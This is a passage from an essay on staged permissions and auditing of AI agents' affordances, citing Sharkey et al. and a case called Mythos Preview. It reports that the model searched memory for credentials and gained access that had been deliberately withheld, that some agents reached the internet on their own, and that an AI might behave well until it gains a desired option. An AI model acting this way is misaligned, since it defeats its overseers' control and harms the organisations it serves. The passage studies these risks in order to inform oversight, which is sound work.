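A more hopeful reply to the argument from stable values is that people choose an AI system's permissions, and can widen them in steps or withdraw them if something goes wrong. The company could first let the backup agent move old files to a folder from which anyone can restore them. If that went well for some months, it could let the agent delete files from a single disk. Each step would show what the agent does with a new option while a mistake would still do little damage.

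In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues develop this idea into a proposal for regulating AI. They use the term *available affordances* for a system's resources and opportunities for influencing the world, such as internet access. They argue that auditors should review any decision to expand these affordances, including decisions to release a system to more people, connect it to new tools or loosen its guardrails. They recommend releasing a system in stages, beginning with trusted researchers, and requiring an audit before each new stage.

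Under this proposal, giving a system a command line would be a reason to audit it even if nobody had retrained the model. This fits the argument from stable values, because the old test results are no longer sufficient when the system has more options. Sharkey and colleagues also want auditors to examine both a system's propensities and its capabilities.

An audit before each step may still be too brief. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. They favor staged deployment with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Even this would not expose an AI that behaves well until it gets the option it has been waiting for.

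An agent's options can also grow without anyone's permission. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's *contextual capabilities*, meaning what it can do with its present affordances, from its *reachable capabilities*, which also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain. In their example, a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator. So an auditor who approves a web browser also has to consider everything the system could reach through it.

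A system may be able to reach things its developer meant to keep from it. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also found their own way onto the internet. In its risk update, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company considered, so Anthropic can't rely on limited access alone to rule any of them out.

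Greater skill also adds options. If a company moves its backup agent to a more capable model, the agent has more options even if its permissions stay the same. An agent with fixed weights can also gain options by reading a manual or learning a technique from another agent. The company can quickly revoke the agent's command-line access, but that won't restore deleted files or erase a password the agent has copied to another machine.

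People also have reasons to broaden an agent's permissions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more freedom and less supervision than earlier models because it seemed so reliable. A good record with few options can thus become the reason for granting more, even though stable values don't justify inferring that the agent will behave as well with them. Carlsmith points out that we could try to keep a superintelligent AI locked in a box if we didn't need it for anything, but using it means giving it some options to affect the world.
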